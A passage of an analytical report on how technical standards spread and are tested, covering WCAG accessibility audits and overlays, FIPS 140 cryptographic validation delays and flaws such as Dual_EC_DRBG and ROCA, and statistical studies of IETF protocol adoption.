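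Software alone can apply the rule that checks whether an image has a text alternative, but the rule that checks whether the text describes the image generally needs a person. Tool makers run their tools on the rules' sample pages, and W3C publishes how the results compare with the expected ones. Passing a rule usually means only that the criterion needs further testing, so the rules make verdicts more consistent but don't test everything WCAG requires.

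Human evaluators don't reliably agree on conformance either. When W3C developed WCAG 2.0, its working test for a criterion was that at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on whether a page met it. Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2012), in *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?*, asked 25 experienced evaluators to audit four pages. Agreement almost never reached 80% and averaged 70% to 75%. Two experts together caught at most 76% of the true problems. Four pages is a small sample, and the evaluators worked separately, whereas a real audit team would confer. Even so, a site owner who pays for an expert audit can't be sure that another expert would reach the same verdict.

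### Why most sites still fail

Most of the common errors are easy to fix. accessiBe's *95 Percent of Websites Still Fail Basic WCAG Standards* (2026), a paid article by a company that sells accessibility software, notes that an image needs one extra attribute and a form label takes two lines of code. It attributes the failures to nobody checking for them while the site is being built. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why so few firms assign someone to check.

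Weak incentives are probably the main reason conformance is low. In the adoption condition, free tools lower *c*, but *e* is close to zero because a shop gains almost nothing when other shops become accessible. The direct benefit *v* is hard for the owner to see, since a customer who can't use the checkout tends to leave without complaining. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* similarly argues that failures persist partly because organisations find it easy to overlook the effect on disabled users.

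More complex pages also give developers more chances to make errors. The average home page had 782 elements, such as headings, images and buttons, in 2019 and 1,437 in 2026. accessiBe puts the latest yearly rise at 22.5%, but WebAIM's figure for 2025 was 1,257, which makes the rise 14%. Elements increased faster than errors in 2026, so errors per element fell slightly even though errors per page rose.

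Much of this complexity comes from code the site's owner didn't write. In 2025, pages that used Google's AdSense had 29% more errors than average, and pages with Swiper, a popular library for sliding images, had 44% more. Pages with ARIA, a set of labels that developers add to help screen readers, averaged 59 errors in 2026, against 42 for pages without it. WebAIM warns that pages with ARIA are also more complex, so ARIA may not be the cause of the extra errors. But in 2025, 35% of menus marked up with ARIA created barriers because developers left out other code the menus need.

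Some design tools may help. Home pages built with Webflow, a website builder, averaged 28 errors in 2025, while those on the shopping platform Shopify averaged 70. Part of the difference is due to shops having more products, images and forms. A free checker helps only if somebody runs it, but a company that fixes a template can improve thousands of sites, including those whose owners have never heard of WCAG.

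Training seems to matter too, though the evidence comes from firms that sell accessibility services. News Wire describes a survey of 2,530 digital professionals for one such firm, Level Access. Organisations that were improving on every measure stood out for training, governance and shared responsibility, and used AI only slightly more than the rest. Among respondents who used AI, 51% said it had sped up development but only 30% said the same of testing. AudioEye's *AI search has moved the digital front door* (2026) reports that 44% of organisations manage accessibility themselves, and that 64% of those say they lack the expertise to do it well.

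### Legal duties and enforcement

In April 2024, the US Justice Department adopted a rule that requires state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until April 2026. Four days before that deadline, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved it to 26 April 2027 and extended the deadline for smaller governments and special districts to 26 April 2028.

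The Department had set the original dates partly because it believed more technology was available to make websites accessible. It later concluded that it had overestimated governments' staff and technology, and that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. One school association had warned that districts would resort to "box-checking" to meet the deadline. Higher Ed Dive's *Colleges get another year to comply with web accessibility deadlines* cites a 2025 survey in which only 14% of school communications staff said their districts had finished or nearly finished the work.

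Disability groups replied that governments had known for years the duty was coming, and that the delay rewarded those that had done nothing. Accessibility organisations told the White House budget office that even complex learning technology can be made accessible, especially if developers plan for it from the start. The health department also postponed its rule for organisations it funds. The National Federation of the Blind has sued over both delays, according to MeriTalk's *Lawsuit Challenges Delay of Federal Web Accessibility Protections*.

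Private businesses in the US face a less definite duty. Disabled people can sue them under the Americans with Disabilities Act, but no federal regulation under the Act requires their websites to meet WCAG, and Seyfarth's *DOJ Extends ADA Title II Website Accessibility Deadlines for Governmental Entities* (2026) describes work on such a rule as paused indefinitely. Nakata (2026), in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, finds that the result of a case can depend on where the plaintiff files it. The penalty a firm would avoid by spending money on accessibility is therefore real but hard to predict.

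The EU has gone further with private firms. The European Accessibility Act took effect on 28 June 2025 (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 2026). It covers services such as online shopping, consumer banking and e-books, but exempts very small service firms. An earlier directive has covered public bodies' websites since 2020. The technical requirements are in the European standard EN 301 549, which takes its web criteria from WCAG. AudioEye's *AI Search Is Routing Users to the Least Accessible Pages* (2026) found 25% more issues per page on EU sites than on US ones in the Act's first year. Without an earlier figure, this comparison can't show whether the Act has helped.

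American government sites are the best sign that legal duties can work. In 2025, home pages ending in .gov averaged 19.6 detected errors, against 51 for all home pages. US federal agencies have been legally required to make their websites accessible since 2001. Government sites also carry few advertisements and sell less, so the law probably accounts for only part of the gap.

### Overlays

An overlay is a product sold as a way to make a website accessible without rebuilding it. The owner adds a line of code that loads a script, which changes the page in each visitor's browser. The script may add missing labels, generate descriptions of images or offer a menu for changing colours and text size. Some sellers have advertised overlays as automatic compliance with WCAG.

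Sellers of automated products argue that manual methods can't keep up with the amount of code that firms publish. accessiBe, one of the best-known overlay companies, says failures are accumulating faster than existing approaches can deal with them. A script that repairs some colours and labels might be an improvement for a small shop that would otherwise do nothing.

The claim that an overlay can make a website fully compliant is hard to defend, because an overlay can only repair problems that software can identify, and software can't reliably judge whether a description serves an image's purpose. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced that accessiBe would pay $1 million to settle allegations that it had misled customers by claiming its product could make any website comply with WCAG. Many accessibility specialists have also signed a public statement against overlays, partly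 because the scripts can interfere with the screen readers people already use.

AudioEye, which sells automation combined with expert repairs, reports that 38% of companies sued over accessibility already had a widget of this kind. A widget therefore doesn't prevent a lawsuit, but the figure doesn't show that widgets make one more likely, because AudioEye doesn't say what share of similar companies that were not sued had one.

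### When the science moves on

In *Safe on Paper*, pawn002 criticises the contrast formula, writing as the developer of a colour-checking tool that spread through parts of the US government. The formula ignores the thickness of letters, and it accounts for their size only by setting a lower threshold for large text. According to pawn002, it passes some colour combinations that people with low vision can't read, and designers learned which colours passed without learning why.

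A newer formula, the Accessible Perceptual Contrast Algorithm (APCA), treats light text on dark backgrounds differently from dark text on light ones. The grey that scored 4.54:1 on white also passes WCAG on black, at 4.62:1. Under APCA, it scores about 72 on white but only 30 on black, below the minimum of 60 that APCA's guidance suggests for text people need to read. White text on a mid-grey background (136 on the 0 to 255 scale) fails WCAG at 3.5:1 but scores 69 under APCA, above that minimum.

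A team that trusts APCA can therefore break the law by choosing colours it believes are easier to read. pawn002 wanted to add APCA to the tool but first had to persuade the people responsible for delivery, legal liability and consistent rules across the organisation, because contracts and regulations were based on the old formula.

The guidelines' defenders can reasonably reply that W3C based 4.5:1 on the 3:1 that older standards recommended for people with normal sight, and raised it to allow for the contrast sensitivity lost at about 20/40 vision. The ratio is a minimum, so designers can choose colours that satisfy both formulas. APCA is also not an agreed replacement. W3C removed it from the draft of WCAG 3, the planned successor, in 2023, and pawn002 acknowledges that the group evaluating it has gone inactive. A page that meets a new version of WCAG 2 must also meet the old ones, so W3C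 could add a stricter test but couldn't start accepting colours that fail the current one.

Governments also want the text to stay the same. The Justice Department delayed its rule partly because the 2018 version of WCAG links to explanatory pages that W3C continues to edit. The Department argued that governments could not know what the law required of them if those pages might change without notice. W3C treats the pages as guidance, not requirements, so the objection may be overstated. But it conflicts with pawn002's objection, and a standards body whose text has become law will find it hard to satisfy both.

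## Cryptographic modules: FIPS 140 and compulsory laboratory testing

A US company's encryption product must pass laboratory testing before the company can sell it to federal agencies, whereas the company can launch an inaccessible website and risk being sued later. The encryption standard is FIPS 140 (Federal Information Processing Standard 140), which sets security requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs it or manages the keys. A module can be a chip, an encrypted USB drive or a code library inside a larger program. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, and "validation" is their word for certification.

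Sellers comply because agencies may not rely on unvalidated cryptography. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext, so an agency can't use such a module to meet an encryption requirement, however good it is. In the adoption condition, *s* is very large because a firm can't sell to this market without validation. The rule is also harder to evade than the GOSIP purchasing mandate, which agencies could obey by buying products and leaving them unused.

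Some customers may still buy a product for its certificate but not run it in the configuration the certificate covers. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) quotes a sales engineer who said that over 90% of buyers of his or her company's validated key-storage devices ran them with FIPS mode off. This is one salesperson's estimate, and many of those buyers may be private firms that aren't required to use FIPS mode.

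### From vendor to certificate

The vendor first hires a laboratory, which must be accredited by a separate NIST programme (NIST, *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees*, 2016). The laboratory tests the module at one of four levels. Level 1 has the fewest requirements and is common for software, while hardware at levels 2 to 4 must also resist or respond to physical tampering. Since FIPS 140-3, the latest version, the requirements have come from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and the test methods from its companion, ISO/IEC 24759.

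While the module is at the laboratory, it can appear on NIST's public *IUT list*, which NIST describes as a marketing service for vendors. NIST knows little about the product at this point. When the laboratory submits its report, the module moves to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, which shows the stage each module has reached. The laboratory pays a fee, and a government reviewer reads the report and sends comments. The laboratory answers them, with the vendor's help if necessary. If the answers are satisfactory, NIST issues a certificate, normally valid for five years.

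Much of the wait can come before the government sees anything. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026), a copy of NIST's list, shows that Apricorn's Aegis Secure Key 3.0, an encrypted USB drive, was at a laboratory from 8 November 2024. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that the drive reached NIST's fee stage on 31 March 2026, almost 17 months later. It joined the queue for review on 16 April and was under review by late July.

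### Correct algorithms and secure modules

The module's algorithms need their own certificates. The tester runs each algorithm on known inputs and compares the results with the known outputs. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns the text "abc" into a value that begins ba7816bf, and an implementation that returns anything else is wrong. Two testers can't disagree about the verdict, whereas they can for most of WCAG.

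A library can encrypt correctly and still leave the key where another program can read it. NIST therefore told vendors under FIPS 140-2 that algorithm certificates alone did not make a product compliant. The laboratory also checks that the module as a whole tests itself at startup and can erase its keys. The vendor has to document where the module gets its randomness, because an attacker who can guess the key doesn't need to break the algorithm.

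The certificate for a library used by Go programs shows how the two kinds of testing fit together. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists each of the library's approved algorithms with a link to its algorithm certificate. The module certificate covers the library at level 1 until 12 November 2031, but only when the library runs in its approved mode. It marks physical security as not applicable. It gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the library, so a program can use the certified code with a weak key and get weak protection.

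### The queue

The US Commerce Department approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, few of the major technical requirements changed, but laboratories and reviewers needed new procedures. NIST began accepting modules under the new version in September 2020. A year later it stopped taking new modules under FIPS 140-2, except for some that got extensions until April 2022. Reviewers had to keep up with the old submissions while preparing for the new ones, and NIST warned that the queue would probably keep growing well into 2021.

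The delays lasted much longer. atsec's *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates* (2022) reports that the first four certificates were issued in December 2022, more than two years after submissions opened. All four were for versions of one Apple library. In slides for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff and counted only seven validations across August and September 2025.

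The queue has since shortened. The table combines NIST's lists with Lawlor's figures, sec-certs' copies of those lists and a July 2026 count by FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services.

| Date | Modules at laboratories | Modules with the government programme |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 243 | 236 |
| February 2026 | 218 | no figure |
| July 2026 | 234 | 245 to 285 |
| September 2026 | no figure | 201 |
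| November 2026 | 226 | 183 |

July is given as a range because two sources report different figures. FedRAMP gave 285 without naming the day, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) lists 245 for 25 July.

By November, few modules were waiting for a review to begin. Of the 174 modules that NIST named on its list of 183, 71 were under review and 12 were waiting for one, four of them since 2025. Another 50 were waiting for their laboratory to answer comments, and 15 were waiting for a resubmission. More reviewers would therefore shorten only part of the remaining delay.

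NIST has also issued certificates faster. UD info (2026), a maker of storage drives, received certificate 5479 on 12 August 2026, and atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate 5571 to 9 November. If NIST numbers certificates in order, it issued about one a day between those dates, compared with seven in two months a year earlier. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) counted 854 certificate records under FIPS 140-3 by December.

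NIST's review fees have risen, but they are a small part of the cost of validation. NIST charged $8,000 to review a new level 1 module in October 2019, $10,000 by 2022 and $16,000 from January 2025. The 2026 fee for level 4 is $19,000. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that validation can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months, including the laboratory and consultants. That estimate is for specialised key-storage hardware, so a simple software library may cost less.

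Smaller vendors can avoid much of this by using a module that is already validated. Hurst reports that OpenSSL, whose free encryption library is built into many products, lets vendors put their own name on its certificate if they leave the module unchanged. A validated library thus works as a design tool, lowering *c* for every firm that builds on it.

### Attempts to shorten the wait

In 2024 NIST introduced interim validations to reduce the queue and to get enough modules through before the FIPS 140-2 certificates expired, according to Gervis (2024) in *NIST Announces Availability of FIPS 140-3 Interim Validation Option*. NIST offered the option to vendors that had submitted modules before January 2024 and took their requests in queue order. Reviewers examined these modules less rigorously, and the certificates lasted two years rather than five, according to atsec's *Final call to submit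 for interim validation*. NIST stopped accepting interim submissions after 1 December 2024, having already closed the option to new vendors.

Laboratories disagree about how well the interim certificate scheme worked. atsec described the queue as "much improved" by the time the scheme closed. Lawlor said in 2025 that the interim certificates hadn't significantly reduced waiting times. Both may be right if the queue shrank in 2024 and then grew again. The scheme also postponed some validation work, because a certificate issued in summer 2024 would expire in summer 2026, and the vendor would then need a full validation to stay on the active list.

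Automation has gone furthest in checking paperwork. atsec's *First SP800-140Br1 compliant FIPS 140-3 certificates* describes a system in which laboratories submit parts of a module's documentation as structured data. Software then checks the format and applies rules, so reviewers no longer have to compare the same facts in several documents. A more ambitious project aims to automate module validation itself. atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* mentions a demonstration server, a finished report and a second in draft. A project at this stage probably explains little of the recent fall in the queue.

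A simpler change may have done more to shorten the queue. According to Lawlor, NIST planned to speed up reviews from October 2025 by giving some modules, such as level 1 software, a more focused review. It aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026. It missed the second target, but few modules were waiting for a review in November, which suggests that it had nearly eliminated the queue by then. Whether narrower reviews miss more faults is unknown.

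### What happened to the old certificates

*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to NIST's historical list on 21 September 2026. Agencies may keep using the affected modules and buy more of them for existing systems, but should not choose them for new systems. The move does not indicate a fault in the modules, since nothing in them had changed.

The deadline was awkward for cloud providers whose new modules were still in the queue. FedRAMP let them switch to a module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep their historical one, or adopt their new module before its validation was complete. A provider that chose either of the last two options had to record an open vulnerability. FedRAMP acknowledged that the backlog was NIST's and declined to say which risk was better.

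A certificate can also lose its status before it expires. NIST's *Archived Notices* records that, at the end of 2017, NIST moved validations to the historical list if the module used certain older methods for encrypting keys. This lets the government tighten a requirement without waiting for existing certificates to expire, but it makes validation less predictable for vendors.

### A fixed product is a different product

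A certificate covers an exact version of a module, so if a vendor repairs a security flaw, the repaired version is no longer the one the laboratory tested. The vendor can release the fix and wait for approval, though customers who need validated cryptography may hesitate to install it, or it can keep supplying the certified version with its known flaw. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* takes its title from this problem.

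NIST has cheaper review processes for small changes. In 2026 it charged $2,500 to review a fix for a publicly listed vulnerability, $5,500 for a broader update, and $16,000 or more for a new module. But a change that doesn't meet the criteria for one of the cheaper processes makes the product a new module, which a laboratory must test in full, according to atsec's *FIPS newsletter* (2020). Vendors can also avoid some reviews by keeping the validated code small. OpenSSL puts it in a separate component called a provider, so its developers can fix bugs elsewhere in the library without changing the validated code.

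New features take longer to certify than repairs. OpenSSL 3.5 came out in April 2025 with two algorithms designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and it received its certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026. By then, Hurst notes, browsers were already using such encryption for ordinary customers. In December, only 23 of the 854 certificate records covered either algorithm. Eight software certificates covered the one for digital signatures, and six of those were issued in November.

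Even after a new module is certified, customers have to wait for each vendor to put it into its product and test it there. If a program has OpenSSL built into it, updating the computer's copy doesn't help, because the program will keep using its own. The laboratory also tested the module on particular operating systems, and its tests may not cover use on others.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: the standard was at fault

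808bits lists several serious flaws in modules that had passed validation. One was in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST published in 2006 with help from the National Security Agency (NSA). Computers use such generators to make keys, so anyone who can predict the output can work out the keys.

The generator starts from a secret number *s* and two points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, which the standard prints. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. At each step, the generator outputs most of one coordinate of *s*·*Q* and uses a coordinate of *s*·*P* as its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *d*·*Q*. They see the output, try about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part and recover *s*·*Q*. Then they multiply by *d*:

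*d*·(*s*·*Q*) = *s*·(*d*·*Q*) = *s*·*P*

This gives them the next secret number and, from it, all later output.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the possibility in 2007. NIST did not advise against using the generator until 2013, after press reports based on leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew *d*.

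The algorithm test checked whether an implementation produced the right output from a given starting value. A correct implementation passed but was as weak as the standard, and no conformance test could have caught the fault because it was in the document that defined conformance. Testing could even discourage vendors from making a safer version, because to get validated they had to use the points printed in the standard instead of choosing their own.

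### ROCA: the tests did not look at the range of keys

In 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a library for making RSA keys. Infineon, a German chip maker, supplied the library for use in identity cards, security tokens and the security chips in laptops. An RSA key depends on two large prime numbers that must stay secret. To save time, Infineon's library built its primes from a formula, which left far fewer to choose from. An attacker could recognise an affected key from its public half and, for some common key lengths, work out the secret primes at a cost within reach of a well-funded criminal. In Estonia, about 750,000 identity cards contained vulnerable chips.

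The chips had certificates under FIPS 140-2 and another security scheme. An ordinary test of one of these keys would have found two primes of the right length and a signature that verified correctly, but it would not have shown that the primes came from too small a set. Known-answer testing is little help because a random process has no single correct output. Someone had to study the generator's design or compare many keys, and the researchers noticed the pattern by comparing keys.

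Testing requirements can also occasionally cause a flaw. 808bits cites a validated YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely, whose compulsory self-tests created a weakness.

### Does the testing justify the delay?

The critics' best evidence is the 19-month wait for OpenSSL. A federal system may have to adopt new encryption by a certain date while the products it is allowed to use have no certificate for it. Hurst also finds that customers often can't solve this themselves, because replacing the module would mean paying for a laboratory and maintaining the code. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* discloses that he has advised Binarly, a software security firm, but anyone can check his dates against the public certificates.

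Defenders of compulsory testing can point to errors that laboratories found before products reached customers. In the early 2000s, NIST's presentations on the programme reported security flaws in nearly half of the modules tested and about a quarter of the algorithm implementations. These figures are old and come from the programme itself, but even half those rates would be a good reason to test. Products have probably improved since, partly because developers can now run similar algorithm tests themselves.

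Government review also finds problems, though it is less clear how serious they are. NIST charges laboratories extra for deficient reports. It says that some deficiencies are missing documents and others are security-related failures to meet the standard, but it doesn't say how many there are of each. Reviewers often have questions, and 50 modules were waiting for answers in November 2026, but a question doesn't necessarily mean that a module has a flaw.

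Algorithm testing is therefore easier to justify than a lengthy review of every module. Algorithm tests are precise and mostly automatic, and they catch errors that a buyer would never notice. The long waits come mainly from the laboratory work and government review of the whole module, and there is little public evidence of how many dangerous products these steps stop. Even 808bits, which criticises what people read into certificates, considers validation a sensible minimum for purchases and credits the programme with driving a generation of fraudulent encryption products off the market.

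## What the cases share, and what larger studies of adoption find

The five cases cover eight standards or groups of standards, three from the internet and two from health records.

| Standard | Conformance testing | Design tools | Structured feedback | Mandate | Benefit from other adopters | Uptake | Conformance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSI | Laboratory tests | Little free code | Slow committee drafting | US federal purchasing, 1990–95 | Large | Low | Known only for tested products | Small, for lack of users |
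| TCP/IP | Mostly tests between products | Free code | Trials during drafting | ARPANET switch, 1983 | Large | Nearly universal | Good enough for products to connect | Different makers' computers can communicate |
| Web standards | Shared public suite | The same suite | Surveys and a yearly joint project | None | Large | All major browsers | About 95% of the tests chosen for 2025 | Fewer differences between browsers |
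| HL7 version 3 | Funded in Canada | Mostly late | Mostly late | Condition of Canadian funding | Large | Low outside national programmes | No good data | Systems often still incompatible |
| FHIR | Connectathons, later a free test tool | Free libraries and test servers | Trial releases | US certification rule, from end of 2022 | Large | 70% of US hospitals in 2024 | No good data | Limited so far |
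| LEED | Review of documents | Modelling software, calculators | Rulings, pilot credits | Many governments' own buildings | Small or negative | About 5% of US commercial floor area | Checked for designs, rarely for energy bills | Offices use about a tenth less energy, or less |
| WCAG | Free scanners, expert audits | Free checkers, templates | Public drafts, slow change | Public bodies, many EU firms | Close to zero | No reliable count | Below 4.1% of leading home pages | Barriers remain on most sites |
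| FIPS 140 | Compulsory laboratory tests | Validated libraries | Slow to act on a known flaw | US federal purchasing | Small | High among suppliers to US agencies | High for the exact version tested | Some flaws caught, others missed |

Every standard in the table that spread widely gave adopters a reason beyond the three supports to follow it, such as other systems to exchange data with, higher rents or access to federal buyers. OSI had careful tests and WCAG has free tools, but neither gave most potential users a strong enough reason of this kind.

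A mandate can give people a reason to adopt a standard when they have no other, if they can't comply merely on paper. US agencies could do that with OSI. High costs can outweigh a reward, as they seem to have done for most Canadian vendors offered funding for HL7 version 3. Encryption vendors accept the cost of FIPS 140 because the reward is larger.

Some technologies, such as CSS zoom, have spread with very little support from conformance testing, design tools or user feedback. The evidence that these supports improve conformance is clearer than the evidence that they increase adoption, especially in browsers.

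Eight standards are too few to separate these explanations. Testing, tools, feedback, a mandate and a benefit from other adopters can each be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations, and most have no example here. Rival standards also differed in several ways. TCP/IP had free code, a paying sponsor and a head start over OSI. The choice of cases may also bias the comparison, because people write histories of standards that won or failed expensively, and seldom of the many that nobody noticed. If many of the forgotten standards had good test suites, the table overstates how useful testing is.

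### Eight protocols and seven factors

Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, tried to draw general lessons from eight case studies of internet technology. Their review is RFC 5218. They counted a protocol as successful if it met its original goals and came into wide use. By that definition, six of the eight cases were successes:

- HTTP, together with the HTML page format
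- IPv4, the addressing part of TCP/IP
- SSH, for logging in securely to a distant computer
- WEP, the first encryption for Wi-Fi
- RADIUS, for checking users' logins
- NAT, which lets several computers share one internet address

The failures were WAP, an early way to bring web pages to mobile phones, and inter-domain multicast, which sends one stream to receivers on many networks without a separate copy for each receiver.

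Thaler and Aboba rated each case on seven factors that might affect its initial success. The totals below come from counting their ratings, leaving out any they called unclear, partial or true only later.

| Factor | Successes with it (of 6) | Failures with it (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits exceed costs | 6 | 0 |
| Early adopters benefit before others join | 5 | 0 |
| Free code | 5 | 1 |
| No legal or financial limits on use | 4 | 1 |
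| Open specification | 4 | 1 |
| Open process for maintaining it | 3 | 1 |
| Good technical design | 0 | 0 |

Thaler and Aboba concluded that meeting a real need and being useful to early adopters mattered most. In the adoption condition, a protocol is useful to early adopters when *v* alone exceeds *c*, so the first firm doesn't have to wait for anyone else. Multicast had free code and an open specification, but every router between sender and receiver had to support it. Thaler and Aboba thought free code and open documents decided the outcome mainly when rivals were otherwise similar. Technical quality had little influence at first. WEP, for example, spread widely despite serious security flaws because it had no competitor and each network could switch it on independently.

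Conformance testing isn't among the seven factors. Thaler and Aboba come closest to discussing it in their account of NAT, which spread although its specification was ambiguous and its test cases poorly defined, because each maker could decide which situations to handle. They count a lack of tools against both WAP and multicast but don't say which tools were missing.

"What Makes for a Successful Protocol?" (RFC 5218) rates an open maintenance process, the factor most like structured feedback, as unimportant for initial success. HTTP, SSH and RADIUS all got one only later. The paper's explanation of why RADIUS beat its rival TACACS+ fits this poorly, because it partly credits an open process even though the paper rates RADIUS as lacking one at first.

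Thaler and Aboba drew their conclusions from a few chosen cases, which weakens their evidence. They write that they included only as many cases as they needed to justify their conclusions. They also rated the protocols after the outcome was known, and it is much easier to see that NAT met a real need once millions of people have installed it.

### A sample of 251 internet standards

Nikkhah, Mangal and colleagues (2017) used a sample rather than hand-picked examples in *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption*. Guérin, one of the team, describes the procedure in a 2018 talk, *Network Technology Adoption*. The team started with about 2,500 RFCs that had reached the first or the highest level of IETF standard. They drew about 450, keeping the same mix of technical areas, and had 251 left after cleaning the data. They labelled an RFC a success if its target audience had widely adopted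 it. They also recorded features such as whether the protocol faced an established rival, whether it worked with older versions, and how much of the internet had to change before it was useful.

Guérin reports that about 60% of a random sample of 200 RFCs succeeded, while Nottingham estimates that there are hundreds of failures for every success like HTTP. The two were probably counting different things. An extension that a few dozen network operators all use would be a success by Guérin's definition, but not one comparable to HTTP.

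The team used logistic regression, which relates the odds of success to several features at once:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of success, and each *x* is 1 if the protocol has a given feature and 0 if it doesn't. A feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the odds of success by 2.718 to the power of *b*. If a protocol has even odds and gains a feature with a coefficient of 0.7, its odds become about 2 to 1, and its probability rises from 50% to about 67%.

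Protocols did better if they made other protocols more useful, and worse if they faced an established rival or didn't work with their own earlier versions. A preliminary analysis in *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015) had found that compatibility was important for extensions and new versions but not for entirely new protocols. The pattern also varied by field. For protocols that network operators use to run their networks, only better security and the ability to handle growth made a clear difference.

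The model estimated that IPv6, the 1995 successor to IPv4, had a 1.5% chance of success. The estimate rose to 75% for a hypothetical version that worked with IPv4, could spread gradually and required no changes to other protocols. By 2018, however, Guérin judged that IPv6 had reached the "early majority" stage of adoption, after IPv4 addresses had run out and become expensive. None of the model's features could have accounted for the effect of that shortage.

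### Adding authors, drafts and e-mails

McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, repeated this analysis and then added more data for the 155 of the 251 RFCs that were recent enough to have full records in the IETF's database. The new features included each document's length, its number of drafts, its authors' employers and regions, and the e-mails about each draft.

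They tested each model by leaving out one RFC at a time and predicting its outcome from the rest. One of their measures, AUC, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

| Model | RFCs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original features, after selecting the most useful | 251 | 0.65 |
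| Original features, after selecting the most useful | 155 | 0.62 |
| Expanded features | 155 | 0.72 |
| Expanded features, after selecting the most useful | 155 | 0.82 |
| Decision tree, after selecting the most useful | 155 | 0.84 |

The original features predicted success only slightly better than assuming that every RFC would succeed. On F1, a measure that penalises both missed successes and false predictions of success, they scored 0.762 for the 251 RFCs, compared with 0.757 for that assumption.

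The expanded model did much better, but its best scores may be too high. McQuistin and colleagues had 177 possible features for 155 RFCs, so some were bound to match the outcomes by chance. They appear to have narrowed the list using all 155 RFCs, including the ones they then tested the model on.

Their coefficients are +0.61 for protocols with no established rival and −1.10 for protocols with "unbounded" scope, meaning that the whole internet may have to change. Read in the usual way, as changes in log-odds, these mean that having no rival multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, and unbounded scope cuts them to about a third.

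The coefficients seem to describe the odds of success within each group, without comparing that group with the other RFCs. This simpler interpretation fits the printed figures better. Seventeen of the RFCs had an author in Asia, and their coefficient is −0.8755. If 5 of the 17 succeeded and 12 failed, the natural logarithm of 5/12 is also −0.8755, and a standard significance test gives the same *p*-value that McQuistin and colleagues print, 0.100.

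Read this way, the figures match 33 successes among 51 protocols with no rival (65%) and 9 among 20 that had one (45%). They also match 5 successes among 20 protocols with unbounded scope (25%), compared with a success rate of about 57% across all 155 RFCs. Needing the whole internet to change therefore looks like a serious handicap. Having no rival looks like an advantage, as it does in the larger sample, but with so few protocols the difference could be due to chance.

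### What these studies leave out

Neither team recorded whether a protocol had a test suite, a free code library or an organised way to report problems, so their results can't show whether these supports affect adoption. The results do support other explanations, such as the strength of existing rivals and the amount of coordination a protocol needs.

Two kinds of data in the expanded study relate indirectly to testing and user feedback. RFCs with more words like MUST and SHOULD per page succeeded somewhat more often, though the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.083). Test writers base their assertions on these words, so an RFC with many of them may be easier to test, but the study did not check whether tests existed. The number of drafts and most measures of e-mail discussion had no clear relationship with success. This is weak evidence about user feedback, because a long e-mail debate can take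 place before anyone has tried the protocol.

Practitioners tend to recommend the supports anyway. For *Best Practices for Technical Standard Creation*, Schmidt (2017) consulted more than a dozen experts on behalf of MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. He advises sponsors to keep helping products work together and developing reference implementations for some time after publication. In *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, a veteran of computing standards committees writes that a standard won't fail for lack of test suites or a reference implementation, but that having them may greatly improve its acceptance. The essay also summarises a 1990 study by Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu, who found that standards efforts did best when firms contributed written technical proposals and the sponsors understood the market. Schmidt and the veteran base their advice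 on experience, and neither measured adoption with and without the supports.

### Which came first, the supports or the users?

A study that did count test suites could still mislead, because people write tools and tests for standards that are already popular. Suppose that 50 standards are popular and 50 are not, and that volunteers then write test suites for 40 of the popular ones and 5 of the others. Of the 45 standards with a suite, 89% are popular, compared with only 18% of the 55 without one. The suites appear to make a large difference to popularity, even though they were all written after the standards had become popular or failed to.

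Some of the features McQuistin and colleagues used have this problem. RFCs that replaced an earlier RFC were adopted more often, probably because people rarely write a new version of a protocol that nobody uses. So were protocols that other RFCs cited within a year, but engineers may cite a protocol because it is already catching on.

Software quality and adoption can also influence each other. According to Guérin, few customers wanted IPv6 for years, partly because it worked badly, so equipment and software makers invested little in it. In 2009, barely 40% of the websites his team could reach over IPv6 performed as well as they did over IPv4. By 2013, after demand had begun to grow, 80% did. Better software probably helped IPv6 spread, but makers improved the software because they expected more users.

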